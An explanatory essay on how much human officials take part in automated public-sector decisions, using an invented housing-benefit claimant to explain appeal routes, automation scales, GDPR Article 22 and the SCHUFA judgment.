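# Degrees of human involvement in automated government decisions, and the right to object to them

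## Administrative decisions, the software used in them, and the usual ways to challenge them

An administrative decision is a public authority's ruling on one person's case, such as granting a benefit, refusing a visa or setting a tax bill. Large authorities make thousands of these decisions, and software now does part of the work. It may store the file, check the figures or propose an outcome, and in some offices it issues the decision without an official looking at the case. People have long had ways to challenge such decisions, but most of these developed when officials made every decision.

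Ruth Pell, an invented applicant, is 71, rents a flat in an English town and applies to her council for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. On the application form, she enters her rent, pension and savings. The council then gathers facts by comparing her answers with data from other bodies, and finds a savings account in her name that she did not list. In the assessment, it adds the balance to her other savings and compares the total with the limit in the benefit rules. The total is too high, so the council's ruling is to refuse the claim. It gives her notice of the ruling by letter. The last stage is enforcement, because the council had paid Ruth £600 on account while it looked into the claim and now wants the money back. Ruth says the savings in that account belong to her sister.

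Any mistake was made in gathering the facts, and the arithmetic that followed is correct. Ruth nevertheless challenges the ruling itself. *The Administration and You* (2024), an administrative law handbook from the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation, treats the acts that carry out a decision as part of it, not as new decisions. If the authority has not properly notified a person of a decision, in most legal systems the decision is valid but has no legal effect on her until she hears of it.

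Software could have done any of these stages and an official the others. Ruth's case therefore raises the questions of how much of the decision a human made and what Ruth should be able to do about it. A five-step scale can measure the degree of human involvement, from software that only advises an official to software that decides without one. "Human autonomy" here means the official's freedom to decide Ruth's case, not Ruth's freedom to live as she chooses.

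### Bound decisions and discretion

The refusal of Ruth's claim is a bound decision, meaning that the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. The council must apply the savings ceiling regardless of any sympathy or dislike its officials feel for her. An official has discretion when the law lets them choose between lawful outcomes or weigh the circumstances of a case. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) similarly describes a discretionary power as latitude to choose the most appropriate of several legally admissible decisions. If Ruth had received housing benefit but still couldn't cover her rent, she could have asked for a Discretionary Housing Payment, an extra sum that the council may grant or refuse.

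Discretion can be generous or petty. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives examples of both from the old Dutch student grants office. Officials knew their students and phoned to ask how they were doing. They also awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned a student down after seeing him arrive by car.

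A bound decision is much easier to automate. Its legal basis has an if/then form, which a programmer can turn into a decision tree, and anyone who knows the law can check the result. A discretionary power often comes with only a list of interests for the official to weigh. To automate it, somebody has to set the weights in advance for every future applicant. This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 recommendation, under which an authority should apply its guidelines consistently while still taking account of the particular circumstances of each case.

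Legislatures can avoid the difficulty by changing the law, as Dutch speeding fines show. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. Then the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. A camera now photographs the number plate, a central agency's computer generates the fine, and the amount is fixed whatever the circumstances. A prosecutor could once lower the fine for a driver who proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the law no longer allowed this by the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote. They count the end of arbitrary favours as a gain, but warn that extreme rigidity is arbitrary too. They propose hardship clauses and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request.

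Even a bound decision involves choices, because someone must define "savings" before a computer can add them up. If a programmer wrote the rule as "count every account in the applicant's name", that programmer decided how to treat the sister's money before Ruth applied. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this discretion has passed from case officials to system designers. In a Dutch example they mention, the student finance system's algorithm applied a reading of the travel-expense rules that the administrative court rejected.

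### Written rules and learned patterns

The software in such offices works in one of two ways, or combines both. A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote. For Ruth's claim, it would add the account balances, compare the sum with the ceiling and return "refuse". An official or a judge can trace every refusal to a particular line of the program and check that line against the regulation.

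A learned system has no such line. Its makers collect past cases, perhaps ten thousand old benefit claims, and the outcome of each. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model to make its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. When the council enters Ruth's details, the model returns a score, such as a 0.8 probability that her claim contains an error. The score measures how closely her claim resembles earlier ones that turned out to be wrong, and doesn't establish how much she has in savings. The Council of Europe warns that people cannot fully follow how some systems work, which makes the results hard to explain to the person affected and hard for that person to contest.

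A learned score is an awkward basis for a bound decision, because resembling other people is not a ground for refusal in benefit law. It fits more naturally at an earlier stage, when claims are selected for closer checks. A council might use a score to select Ruth's claim for data matching and then a written rule to refuse it. A letter quoting the rule would not tell her that a score had led to the check. Discretionary decisions raise a different problem. A model trained on the old Dutch grant awards would have learned to give girls less without anyone writing that instruction.

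### Four ways to challenge a decision

The first chance to challenge a decision comes before it is made, at a hearing, which may be a meeting or just an exchange of letters. The authority sets out the facts it means to rely on, and the person replies. Ruth could have explained about her sister, and the authority might never have sent the refusal, though it could still have refused after listening. In Germany, for example, Article 28 of Bavaria's administrative procedure act (Gesetze Bayern, *BayVwVfG 28*) requires an authority to let a person comment on the relevant facts before it issues an act that interferes with that person's rights. The authority may skip the hearing where the circumstances do not call for one, and the article lists acts issued with the help of automatic equipment among such cases.

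The same item in the Bavarian list covers large batches of similar acts, so the drafters probably had the volume of cases in mind. A person can still be denied a hearing in cases where no official may be reading the file. The Council of Europe, by contrast, says people must be able to present facts and arguments even when the algorithm cannot process them, and that the authority should then provide another way to submit them.

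After the authority issues a decision, the person can ask it to reconsider. Of the usual ways to challenge a decision, this internal review can change the most, because the reviewer may correct the facts, correct the law and, where there is discretion, make a different choice. In the Netherlands, the General Administrative Law Act makes this stage mandatory. Bovens and Zouridis report that at the Dutch student finance agency after 1986, it was also the first time a person assessed the application.

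Ruth has one month from the date on her letter to ask for a reconsideration, according to *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*, a guide from the English housing charity Shelter. A late request can succeed within 13 months if she gives a reason. She may first want a written statement of reasons, which Luton Council's *Ask for an explanation (Statement of Reasons)* describes as covering the reasons, the information the council used and the regulations it applied. Under Herefordshire Council's *Appeal a Housing Benefit decision*, a different officer reviews the decision. This helps if the first officer was careless, but less if both officers read the same wrong entry on the same screen. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) also raises the possibility that an algorithm could do the review and produce the same answer.

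A tribunal or court is separate from the authority. In England Ruth can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, with or without a reconsideration first, and its decision binds the council. Housing benefit appeals used to go to review boards within the local authorities. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom*, summarised in the Council of Europe handbook, a London borough's review board did not believe a woman's account of some missing letters and rejected her claim for backdated benefit. The European Court of Human Rights found that her right to a fair hearing had been violated because the board was not independent of the borough whose decision it was reviewing. The boards no longer exist, and the *Housing Benefit and Council Tax Benefit (Decisions and Appeals) Regulations 2001* now define an appeal as one to the First-tier Tribunal.

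Ruth's appeal can succeed without a hearing. Citizens Advice's *Appealing a Housing Benefit decision at a tribunal* explains that the tribunal cancels the hearing if the council changes its decision in her favour beforehand. If the change leaves her worse off, the hearing goes ahead. Trafford Council's *Appeals and reconsidering Housing Benefit decisions* lists matters that a claimant cannot take to the tribunal, including the method of recovering an overpayment and the calculation of Discretionary Housing Payments. Ruth can therefore dispute whose savings they are, but not how the council collects the £600. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal needs permission and an error of law, according to Cumberland Council's *Appeal a Housing Benefit or Council Tax Reduction decision*.

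Bodies outside the authority differ in what they can do about a bad decision. In Australia, according to Lyons and colleagues, a merits review considers the facts, the law and the policy, and can make a fresh decision. A court on judicial review considers only whether the decision-making was lawful, and if it was not, the court can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Ruth needs a merits review because her complaint is about a fact. Courts are further limited when a power is purely discretionary. The Council of Europe notes that they generally cannot compel an authority to use such a power, although they can enforce its limits.

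An ombudsman investigates complaints about public authorities and recommends changes, but usually cannot replace the decision. The office is better able than a tribunal to look beyond a single case. According to Lyons and colleagues, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can examine systemic faults that may not show up in any one case. If the council's data matching had credited hundreds of tenants with relatives' savings, a tribunal would correct Ruth's claim but might never learn of the others.

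### From the official's desk to the system

For most of the twentieth century, the outcome of a case like Ruth's depended mainly on the official who handled it. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, and argued in 1980 that their daily choices in effect became public policy. Bovens and Zouridis describe how their role changed in the Dutch grants office. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and after a new act in 1986 the staff mostly typed in forms while the computer decided, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a "screen-level" bureaucracy. From about 1996 it began to turn into a "system-level" one, in which applicants enter their own data, designers maintain the system and officials see a case only if somebody complains.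 The evidence comes from only two Dutch agencies, and Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large offices that process thousands of cases under legal rules, but the literature review *Digital discretion* also concluded that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. Following a French law of 1978, Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995), the Data Protection Directive, required member states to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

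Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, identified two European Commission concerns behind Article 15. People might lose influence over decisions if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone, and officials might give too much weight to results that looked objective and so abdicate their responsibility. The resulting right was narrow. It covered only decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based on processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. A learned score of Ruth's reliability would qualify, but a program that only adds up her savings probably would not, even if it had completely replaced the official. A successful objection also did not guarantee a new result, because the organisation had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them.

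Bygrave expected the article to matter less in government than in business, because many countries already allowed broad appeals against public authorities. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since repealed the directive and keeps the right in *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. The new article also keeps the word "solely". Read strictly, that word would leave no decisions covered, because people write all programs. Bygrave therefore took it to describe a decision over which no person has any real influence, even if an official's name is on it. On that reading, a Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s who pressed the button without assessing the computer's proposal had taken no part in the decision.

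## Five degrees of automation, from advice to no official at all

The Dutch grants officer who pressed the button without assessing the computer's proposal was present but contributed nothing to the decision. Officials can have several other roles between deciding freely and never seeing the case, and a five-step scale helps to tell them apart. This working scale combines parts of the engineering and legal classifications explained below, and no statute uses it as a test.

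| Step | What the software does | What the official does | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Supplies facts or sorts files | Assesses the claim and decides | No decision |
| 2. Recommendation | Proposes an outcome | Decides whether to follow it | No decision |
| 3. Sign-off | Prepares the outcome | Signs it, or has a chance to stop it | No decision if it needs a signature; otherwise it takes effect |
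| 4. Referral | Decides most cases and passes on the rest | Decides the cases passed on | The software's decisions take effect; the cases passed on wait |
| 5. No official | Decides every case | Has no part in individual cases | The outcome takes effect |

Suppose Ruth Pell's council works at step 1. Its software compares her housing benefit form with bank data and adds a note to her file about an account she did not list. An official reads the note and can phone Ruth about it before deciding. At step 2, the screen also shows a proposed outcome, "refuse: savings over the limit". The official must still write the decision and may choose a different outcome, but sees the proposal before looking at the form.

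At step 3, the software also drafts the refusal letter. In one version of this step, the letter goes out only after an official clicks "approve". In another, it goes out at five o'clock unless an official stops it. The second version is a weaker check because the letter goes out whether the official has read the file and agreed or is off sick that afternoon.

At step 4 the software decides most claims and passes the rest to officials under a rule written in advance. If the rule covers every claim in which the form and the bank data disagree, an official will see Ruth's. If it covers only incomplete forms, her claim will stay with the software, which will refuse it, because she filled in every box. At step 5 there is no such rule, and an official reads Ruth's file only if she complains.

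Steps 1 to 3 normally produce hybrid decisions, to which both a system's output and an official contribute. At step 4 some claimants get a hybrid decision and others a fully automated one, in which no official takes part before the decision takes effect. If software refuses Ruth's claim at step 4, the refusal is just as automated as one at step 5, but the office still has officials who assess claims and could send them more claims by changing the rule. In the case of the five o'clock letter, Ruth's refusal was fully automated if nobody opened her file before the letter went out, even though the council's procedure gave an official the chance to stop it.

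### Ten levels of control over a machine

The oldest classification behind the scale comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, lists ten levels of automation. In the version that later writers usually reproduce, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ only in what the human learns afterwards. The computer always reports at level 7, reports on request at level 8 and reports only when its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the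 human at all.

The list describes how an operator and a machine share control of one task. Step 2 corresponds to level 4, and the two versions of step 3 correspond to levels 5 and 6. The higher levels match the steps less closely. An undersea vehicle has an operator but no applicant, so levels 7 to 10 cover what the operator learns but not whether Ruth ever gets a letter. The list also has no counterpart to step 4, because it describes one task at a time, while a benefits office can divide a queue of claims between software and staff.

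A single list also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. Ruth's council might rate high on acquiring information, because the data matching runs by itself, and on analysis, because software adds up the savings. It would rate low on choosing the action if an official still made every ruling, and high on carrying it out if software sent the letters and collected the £600.

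Ruth may benefit little from this council being at step 1, the step with the most human involvement on the five-step scale. Her refusal is a bound decision, so the official's only useful freedom is to question the bank data, which software gathered without human help. With a Discretionary Housing Payment, the choice of outcome matters more, because an official can accept the same facts and still decide to pay. Who can question the facts is usually a better guide to how much control people have over a bound decision than who signs the ruling.

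### What officials use the output for

Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk groups, partly by nationality. Officials then examined the riskier groups more closely. When a migrants' rights organisation and a law firm challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That would put it at step 1. But *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. This doesn't prove that the sorting caused the refusals, and the algorithm is still not fully known. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

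Palmiotto designed her taxonomy for systems like this one. She worked from Derya Ozkul's survey of European migration and asylum offices. Ozkul used questionnaires, interviews and freedom of information requests, and found some human involvement in most of the systems. Palmiotto first asks whether the outcome is a decision about an individual, and then whether a human plays a meaningful part in it. If no human does, the decision is solely automated; otherwise, she classifies the system by what officials do with its output.

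In automated triage, the output determines how a case moves through the office. The EU Settlement Scheme, which let European residents stay in the United Kingdom after Brexit, received more than 7.2 million applications. Software assigned the applications to caseworkers, sending more complex cases to more senior staff. The European Commission regards such allocation as low risk, because an official who gets an unsuitable file can pass it on. Palmiotto is more concerned and compares it to hospital triage, where a patient given the wrong colour code may come to harm while waiting.

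In automated suspicion, a system singles a person out for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a tool to detect sham marriages, which sorts couples who want to marry into red and green groups. The age gap between the partners is one of the risk factors. A high-risk result could lead to interviews, house visits or a delay of up to 70 days before the wedding. An official chose each of these measures, but investigators would probably not have visited the couple's home without the high-risk result.

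Automated evidence plays a larger part in the decision, because an official uses the output to prove a fact. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two sisters who had fled Somalia, lost their refugee status in Canada after facial recognition software matched their photographs to those of Kenyan citizens. The match was the main evidence against them, and they challenged it with research showing that such software misidentifies black women more often. Germany's migration office uses software to estimate asylum seekers' origins from their dialect. The file may include a result such as "60% Levantine Arabic", and an official must then decide how much that figure proves.

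Ruth's council could use software in all three ways while staying at step 1. It would be triage if software sent her file to a senior officer, suspicion if a score picked out her claim for data matching, and evidence if the official used the matched account to prove that she had too much in savings. A mistake in triage might delay her claim by a few weeks, but she would lose the benefit if the evidence were wrong. One system can be used in more than one of these ways. The marriage tool's risk assessment, for example, remains available to the caseworker if a partner later applies for permanent residence.

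### Human, hybrid and automated decisions

Legal scales can be much simpler. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini's 2026 comparison of national legal systems, divides decisions into human, hybrid and automated. It combines this division with the older one between bound and discretionary decisions, which gives six combinations. A speeding fine from a camera is automated and bound. A social benefit that an official may award after seeing an AI-generated score is hybrid and discretionary. Some bound decisions are still entirely human because an office lacks the money or trained staff to automate them.

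Ferrari Zumbini classifies decisions by who produces them, in order to match safeguards to each type. For a hybrid decision, she wants the reasons to cover both the calculation and the official's assessment. An official who departs from a score should explain why, perhaps by pointing to something the algorithm left out. Where no official takes part, she wants the strictest checks before the system is used and easy ways to contest its decisions afterwards.

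Her hybrid category is broad enough to include both an official who reads a data match and phones Ruth and one who approves a hundred refusals an hour. Palmiotto divides the systems in this category by how officials use the output, and the ten engineering levels divide them by who controls the action, so none of these divisions can replace the others.

These classifications disagree about an official who approves a hundred refusals an hour. The engineers' list puts this at level 5, in the middle, because the computer acts only after approval. Ferrari Zumbini's categories would at first sight make it hybrid, since a human takes the final step. Palmiotto follows European data-protection guidance, under which a decision can be solely automated if the person who approved it merely accepted the output. The disagreement is about whether to classify the procedure on paper or the work that the official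 does. The five-step scale describes the procedure, so step 3 leaves open whether the official's part counts as real. There is a separate legal test for that.

Ferrari Zumbini also suggests that, in the middle of the scale, authorities could ask a system for several scenarios based on different priorities instead of one best answer. For Ruth's Discretionary Housing Payment, software might show one award that gives most weight to her rent arrears and another that gives most weight to her health. The official would then have to choose between priorities. In the engineers' terms, this moves the system from level 4 to level 3, and the official has more to decide even though the software does more work.

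*Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2022) identifies six types of use, which suggests that no number of categories is obviously right. Røhl also studied how Danish authorities used such systems, partly by interviewing 43 policymakers and practitioners. He found that automation tended to have both good and bad effects on the quality of administration, and that much depended on the technology, the working practices and the organisation around it. Two councils at the same step could therefore treat Ruth quite differently.

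### Who has to act to change the result

The engineers' levels 5 and 6 differ only in what happens if the human does nothing. The effect of doing nothing also changes across the five-step scale. At steps 1 and 2, Ruth's claim stays undecided until an official deals with it. With the five o'clock letter, the refusal goes out unless an official stops it. At step 5 the refusal goes out regardless, and it is left to Ruth to read the letter, work out that her sister's account is the problem and ask for a reconsideration within a month.

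A council can choose its default without changing the software. It could, for instance, pay every claim that an official had not refused within 30 days. The program would produce the same recommendation for Ruth as before, but a delay would now benefit her. However, the council would also pay some people who were not entitled to the money, and it might have trouble getting that money back.

The law can also let applicants halt an automated procedure before it ends and ask for a human assessment, as Ferrari Zumbini says it does in Austria. This gives them something like the veto an operator has at level 6. It would help Ruth only if she knew that software was handling her claim and realised in time that something was going wrong.

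### Automating only favourable outcomes

Some systems can grant an application but not refuse it. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned European Union permit for travellers who do not need a visa. Under the ETIAS regulation, software will check each application against EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and risk profiles. It will issue the authorisation automatically if it finds no match, and otherwise send the application to officials in the responsible member state, who will decide whether to grant it.

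ETIAS is not yet operating. Palmiotto expected it to start in mid-2025, but the EU has postponed it again. In August 2026 Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) traced the delay to problems with the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. By mid-October there was still no launch date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a start in 2026 unlikely. The regulation therefore shows how its drafters divided the work between software and officials, but we don't yet know how many travellers' applications officials will review, or how carefully.

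Norway has already put the same division into practice. Palmiotto reported in 2024 that the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration had automated only the approval of applications for family residence permits and citizenship. A caseworker assessed any application that was not approved automatically.

Both systems belong at step 4, and so does a council whose software refuses Ruth's claim and passes only incomplete forms to an official. Ruth's claim would be handled very differently if her council automated only awards. The mismatch between her form and the bank data would then send her claim to an official, who could ask about it. She would wait longer than a neighbour with simpler finances, but software alone could not turn her down.

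The Court of Justice of the European Union required a similar safeguard for automated searches for links to terrorism in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the analysis of telephone and internet users' traffic and location data. Someone must re-examine each match individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities take any measure against the person. The reasoning also suits benefit claims, because a wrong match does its harm when an authority acts on it, and a human check is most useful at that point.

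Still, it can be hard to say which outcomes are favourable. If Ruth asks for £90 a week and the software awards £40, the decision grants part of her claim and refuses the rest. An award can also turn into a debt. If software had automatically paid Ruth the £600 that the council now wants back, the payment would have seemed favourable at the time. A council that automates only favourable outcomes therefore needs to define them carefully, for example as awards of the full amount claimed, and to have an official look at any later demand for repayment.

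Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whereas the EU's parallel directive on law enforcement refers to adverse effects. Palmiotto, following other scholars, concludes from this contrast that Article 22 also covers favourable decisions. Automatically granting a residence permit would then require a legal basis and safeguards, just as automatically refusing one would, even though few people would want to challenge a permit.

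In a system like the Norwegian one, officials also see only the cases that the software could not approve, so they might come to treat the referral itself as a sign that something is wrong. It would be better if Ruth's official could see which fact triggered the referral, not just that the software had not approved her payment.

### Control before use, during operation and after the output

Some authorities describe a system as under human control even though nobody reads the individual files, and in a sense this can be true. Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes three kinds of supervision by when they take place. Before use, people design, test and approve the system. During operation, they monitor it and can intervene. After the system produces its output, but before the authority issues its final decision, they review that output. She calls this last kind "ex-post". Internal review comes later,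 since Ruth can ask for it only once she has her refusal.

Before the council switches on its system, a team might decide to count every account in an applicant's name and test the program on 500 old claims. If none of those claimants held money for a relative, the test would not reveal the flaw. During operation, a manager might watch a daily chart of refusals. A jump from 10% to 30% would be a reason to stop the system, but a single wrong refusal would not be noticeable. Only an official who opened Ruth's file after the software produced its result and before the letter went out would have a chance to ask about her sister.

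The earlier checks are still useful. A single correction to the rule about accounts in an applicant's name could prevent hundreds of mistakes, more than any official could by reviewing files one by one. Estonia, one of the most automated administrations that Ferrari Zumbini examined, relies on this sort of control. Authorities there are responsible for the settings they give the system, and a human must step in when the system cannot protect values such as privacy or the correctness of a decision. Such failures are hard to notice, because an error like Ruth's produces a refusal that looks normal.

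English law, by her account, does not require an employee to check every one of thousands of similar decisions. An authority can use quality control, take samples or offer a human appeal. If the council had an official check one refusal in fifty before the letters went out, the official would take part only in the sampled decisions. The council would learn something about its error rate, but if Ruth's file was not in the sample, her refusal would still have been decided without an official.

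Neither the team that designed the system nor the manager who watches the chart has decided Ruth's case. The designers chose a rule for everyone before Ruth applied, so they could not consider her explanation. The manager works while the council is deciding her claim, but sees only totals. If the manager noticed something odd, held back Ruth's letter and opened her file, the manager would be deciding her case, because they could then reach a different result for her.

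The programmer who defined "savings" had power over the outcome of Ruth's claim but did not decide it. One serious objection is that the programmer arguably did more to refuse her than any official could have. Ferrari Zumbini, like Bovens and Zouridis, sees discretion moving into the design of systems. But the legislators who set the savings limit also made the refusal possible, and nobody would say they assessed her claim. Bygrave's reading of "solely" likewise does not count writing the program as taking part in the decision.

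The designers and managers may still be responsible for a great deal. Spanish law defines an automated administrative act as one carried out in an administrative procedure "without the direct involvement of a civil servant", but still treats it as an act of the public authority. Austria generally requires an authorised person to approve and sign written decisions. The signature identifies someone as responsible, though Ferrari Zumbini considers it merely formal. Ruth's council would therefore be answerable for her refusal at every step of the scale, whether or not anyone there had read her file.

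## When an official's part in a decision counts as real

Suppose an official at Ruth Pell's council clicks "approve" on the refusal of her housing benefit claim without opening her file. Her rights under European Union law may depend on whether that click counts as taking part in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it applies, people have special rights, such as having a person take up the case and getting meaningful information about the logic involved. European regulators count a refusal of housing benefit as a legal effect, so the dispute in a case like Ruth's would be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. If any click were enough to take a decision outside the article, an authority could avoid these duties by having someone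 approve decisions without reviewing them.

Ruth could still ask for a reconsideration and appeal to the tribunal, whether or not the click counted as real involvement. Her council is English, so EU judgments do not bind it. But the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as quoted in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), sets nearly the same test, which is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

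Much automated decision-making only supplements human judgment, and according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), such systems appear to escape Article 22's prohibition on solely automated decisions. The EU's data protection regulators tried to narrow this gap in guidelines they adopted in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. In a passage that the research project PANELFIT quotes, they also allow an organisation that fits none of the exceptions to keep using profiles if it significantly increases the level of human intervention, so the organisation needs to know how much intervention is enough.

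### What the official needs

Under the guidelines, the decision should involve someone who has the authority and competence to change it and who considers all the relevant data. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, expands these criteria into a more detailed list in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

The official must first have the authority to change the outcome. The AEPD gives the counterexample of a prison officer who handles an inmate's request for parole, where the report includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision and only has to carry the decision out. In a bound decision like Ruth's, the authority that matters is the power to find that some of the money isn't hers. The official lacks that authority in practice if the software has no way to exclude an account from the total.

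A competent official understands both the subject of the decision and the system that automates it. The AEPD would want a specialist in the relevant field to review an automated medical diagnosis. Ruth's official would need to know the benefit rules, and that data matching shows whose name is on an account but not who owns the money in it.

An official with authority and training may still be afraid to use them. The AEPD asks whether the organisation limits how many outputs staff may dispute, or makes trouble for those who do. It also asks whether the money already spent on a system discourages people from questioning it. In some cases it suggests that more than one person should supervise.

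The official also needs the right information before the decision takes effect. According to the AEPD, this includes the person's data, how the organisation collected it and any circumstances the system left out. An official would have reason to ask about a sister after seeing Ruth's form beside the bank entry, but not after seeing only "total savings: over limit". On timing, the AEPD gives the example of a passenger whose flight leaves before anyone could step in.

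Finally, the official must have enough time for each case. The AEPD calculates that an official who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

All this shows only that the official could have reached a different result. Under the guidelines, the official should also have considered the case. In their example of a decision that is not solely automated, software in effect makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and "takes account of other factors" before deciding. An earlier draft contrasted a person who decides on a loan using a profile produced purely by automated means with an algorithm that makes the loan decision itself. In its comments on that draft, the campaign group Privacy International (2017) asked the regulators to strengthen the distinction. The request was reasonable, because the person in the first example might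 have nothing to go on except the profile.

An official who considers other factors may still agree with the software. Ruth's official could phone her, hear about the sister, not believe it and refuse the claim. That would be a human decision, even if a poor one, but Ruth couldn't tell this from the letter, which would be identical if the official had clicked without thinking.

Courts and regulators therefore look at how the organisation works. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2022), a think tank that surveyed their decisions under the GDPR, concluded that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement. Palmiotto reports that they examine reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies. These are better evidence of what an office normally does than of what happened to one file. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the required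 level of involvement remains unclear and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made a decision. It would help Ruth to see a log of whether anyone opened her file, for how long and what they did next, but the council holds it. Under the guidelines, organisations should record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved, but that document describes the procedure, which her official may not have followed.

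### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case began when a lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as that group has. OQ asked for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

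The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which was true of the score because software had produced it. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all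 cases". Where a score plays a "determining role" in this way, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

Under a narrower reading, in which only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ. The bank might have had to explain it but generally would not have known how. The CJEU also saw a risk that companies would get round the article by treating the score as mere preparation.

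The Court did not discuss the bank employee's authority, training or time. It did not need to, because it found that the decision had been made earlier, without human involvement. A case can now come under Article 22 either because the official at the end did nothing meaningful or because an earlier output largely settled the matter. An authority that has trained its officials well can answer the first point but not necessarily the second.

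It is less clear how the second way applies to public authorities. Palmiotto considers SCHUFA clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, but expects "determining role" to be harder to apply elsewhere. The Court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all", and it did not have to ask why refusals followed low scores. Officials may refuse because they follow the score, or because they noticed the same unpaid debts that lowered it.

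In its argument about the gap in protection, the Court also assumed three parties: a person, an agency and a bank. Ruth's council matches the data, holds the results and sends the letter, so it has no excuse for being unable to explain the results. A court might therefore conclude that the match was only a preparatory step. The number of parties probably doesn't matter, since the Court's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on it, but the judgment doesn't settle the point.

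Bound decisions cause a further difficulty. Ruth's bank balance would determine the outcome even if a conscientious official read it. If every fact that settles a case played a "determining role", looking up a date of birth in a population register would count as an automated decision in every pension claim. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, and it would make sense to treat a recorded fact differently as long as an official can check and correct it. By that standard, Ruth's data match is preparation for the decision if someone asks her about the account, but comes close to being the decision if nobody does.

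### Rulings on public authorities

A Dutch court faced a similar question before SCHUFA and left it unanswered. SyRI was a government system that combined data from several public bodies to flag possible welfare fraud. Claimants led by the human rights organisation NJCM argued that submitting a risk report on someone was already an Article 22 decision. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a report had a significant effect on people, though not a legal one, but gave no opinion on whether it met the full definition of an automated decision. The court instead considered the effect under the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Since SCHUFA, claimants like these could argue that the report was the decision, but they would have to show that whatever the investigators did next depended heavily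 on it.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a tool that, as Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann describe it, sorted jobseekers into three groups with good, middling or poor prospects of finding work. The service wanted to use the groups to decide how to allocate its resources. The data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020. According to the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody could review whether it followed them.

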